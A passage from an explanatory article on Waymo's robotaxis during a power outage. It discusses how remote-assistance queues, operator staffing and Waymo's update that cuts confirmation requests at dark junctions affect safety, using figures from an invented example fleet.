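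Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free certain cars first. If the queue treats each car separately, an operator could answer a car that cannot move while the one in front of it is still waiting. Congestion may also create further requests, which the invented example leaves out.

Extra staff would help, but a team large enough for the outage would be idle three-quarters of the time on an ordinary day. If an operator's answer about a dark junction also served the next three cars to reach it, the number of operators needed would fall from 53.3 back to 13.3, but a wrong answer would mislead four cars instead of one. Where there is room, the cars could also pull over before asking for help, so that a long wait would do less harm.

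None of these solutions helps if the connection fails. The car then needs a way to reach a safe place without advice, so remote assistance cannot replace an automatic backup.

### What Waymo changed

After the outage, Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It announced an update that would give every car information about regional power failures so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented fleet, 20 operators could keep up only if such an update lengthened the time between requests from 15 minutes to at least 40.

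This gives the car information about its operating conditions from outside its own sensors. A single signal that looks dark to the camera may be broken, or it may be lit but unreadable because of glare. If the car is also informed that the whole district has lost power, it can reasonably treat the camera's reading as correct.

The update also removes a human check from some decisions. If, for example, one confirmation in 200 prevents a dangerous crossing, dropping all 2,000 requests in an outage would let through ten. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how often operators corrected the cars and how much harm the blocked junctions caused, and Waymo gives neither figure in its account.

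Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans, coordinate with the city and update its training for emergency crews, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. It published these plans within days of the outage, so its account contains no evidence that they work. Another large power failure would be a useful test if Waymo published the number of requests at each dark junction and the longest wait for an answer. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, suggested to Axios that Waymo should also hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Drills could measure how the service performs with a slow network or too few operators before a real emergency happens.

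Regulators have not yet decided what remote operators must be able to handle. According to a list of future work published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the original version of the new UN rules does not address remote assistance.
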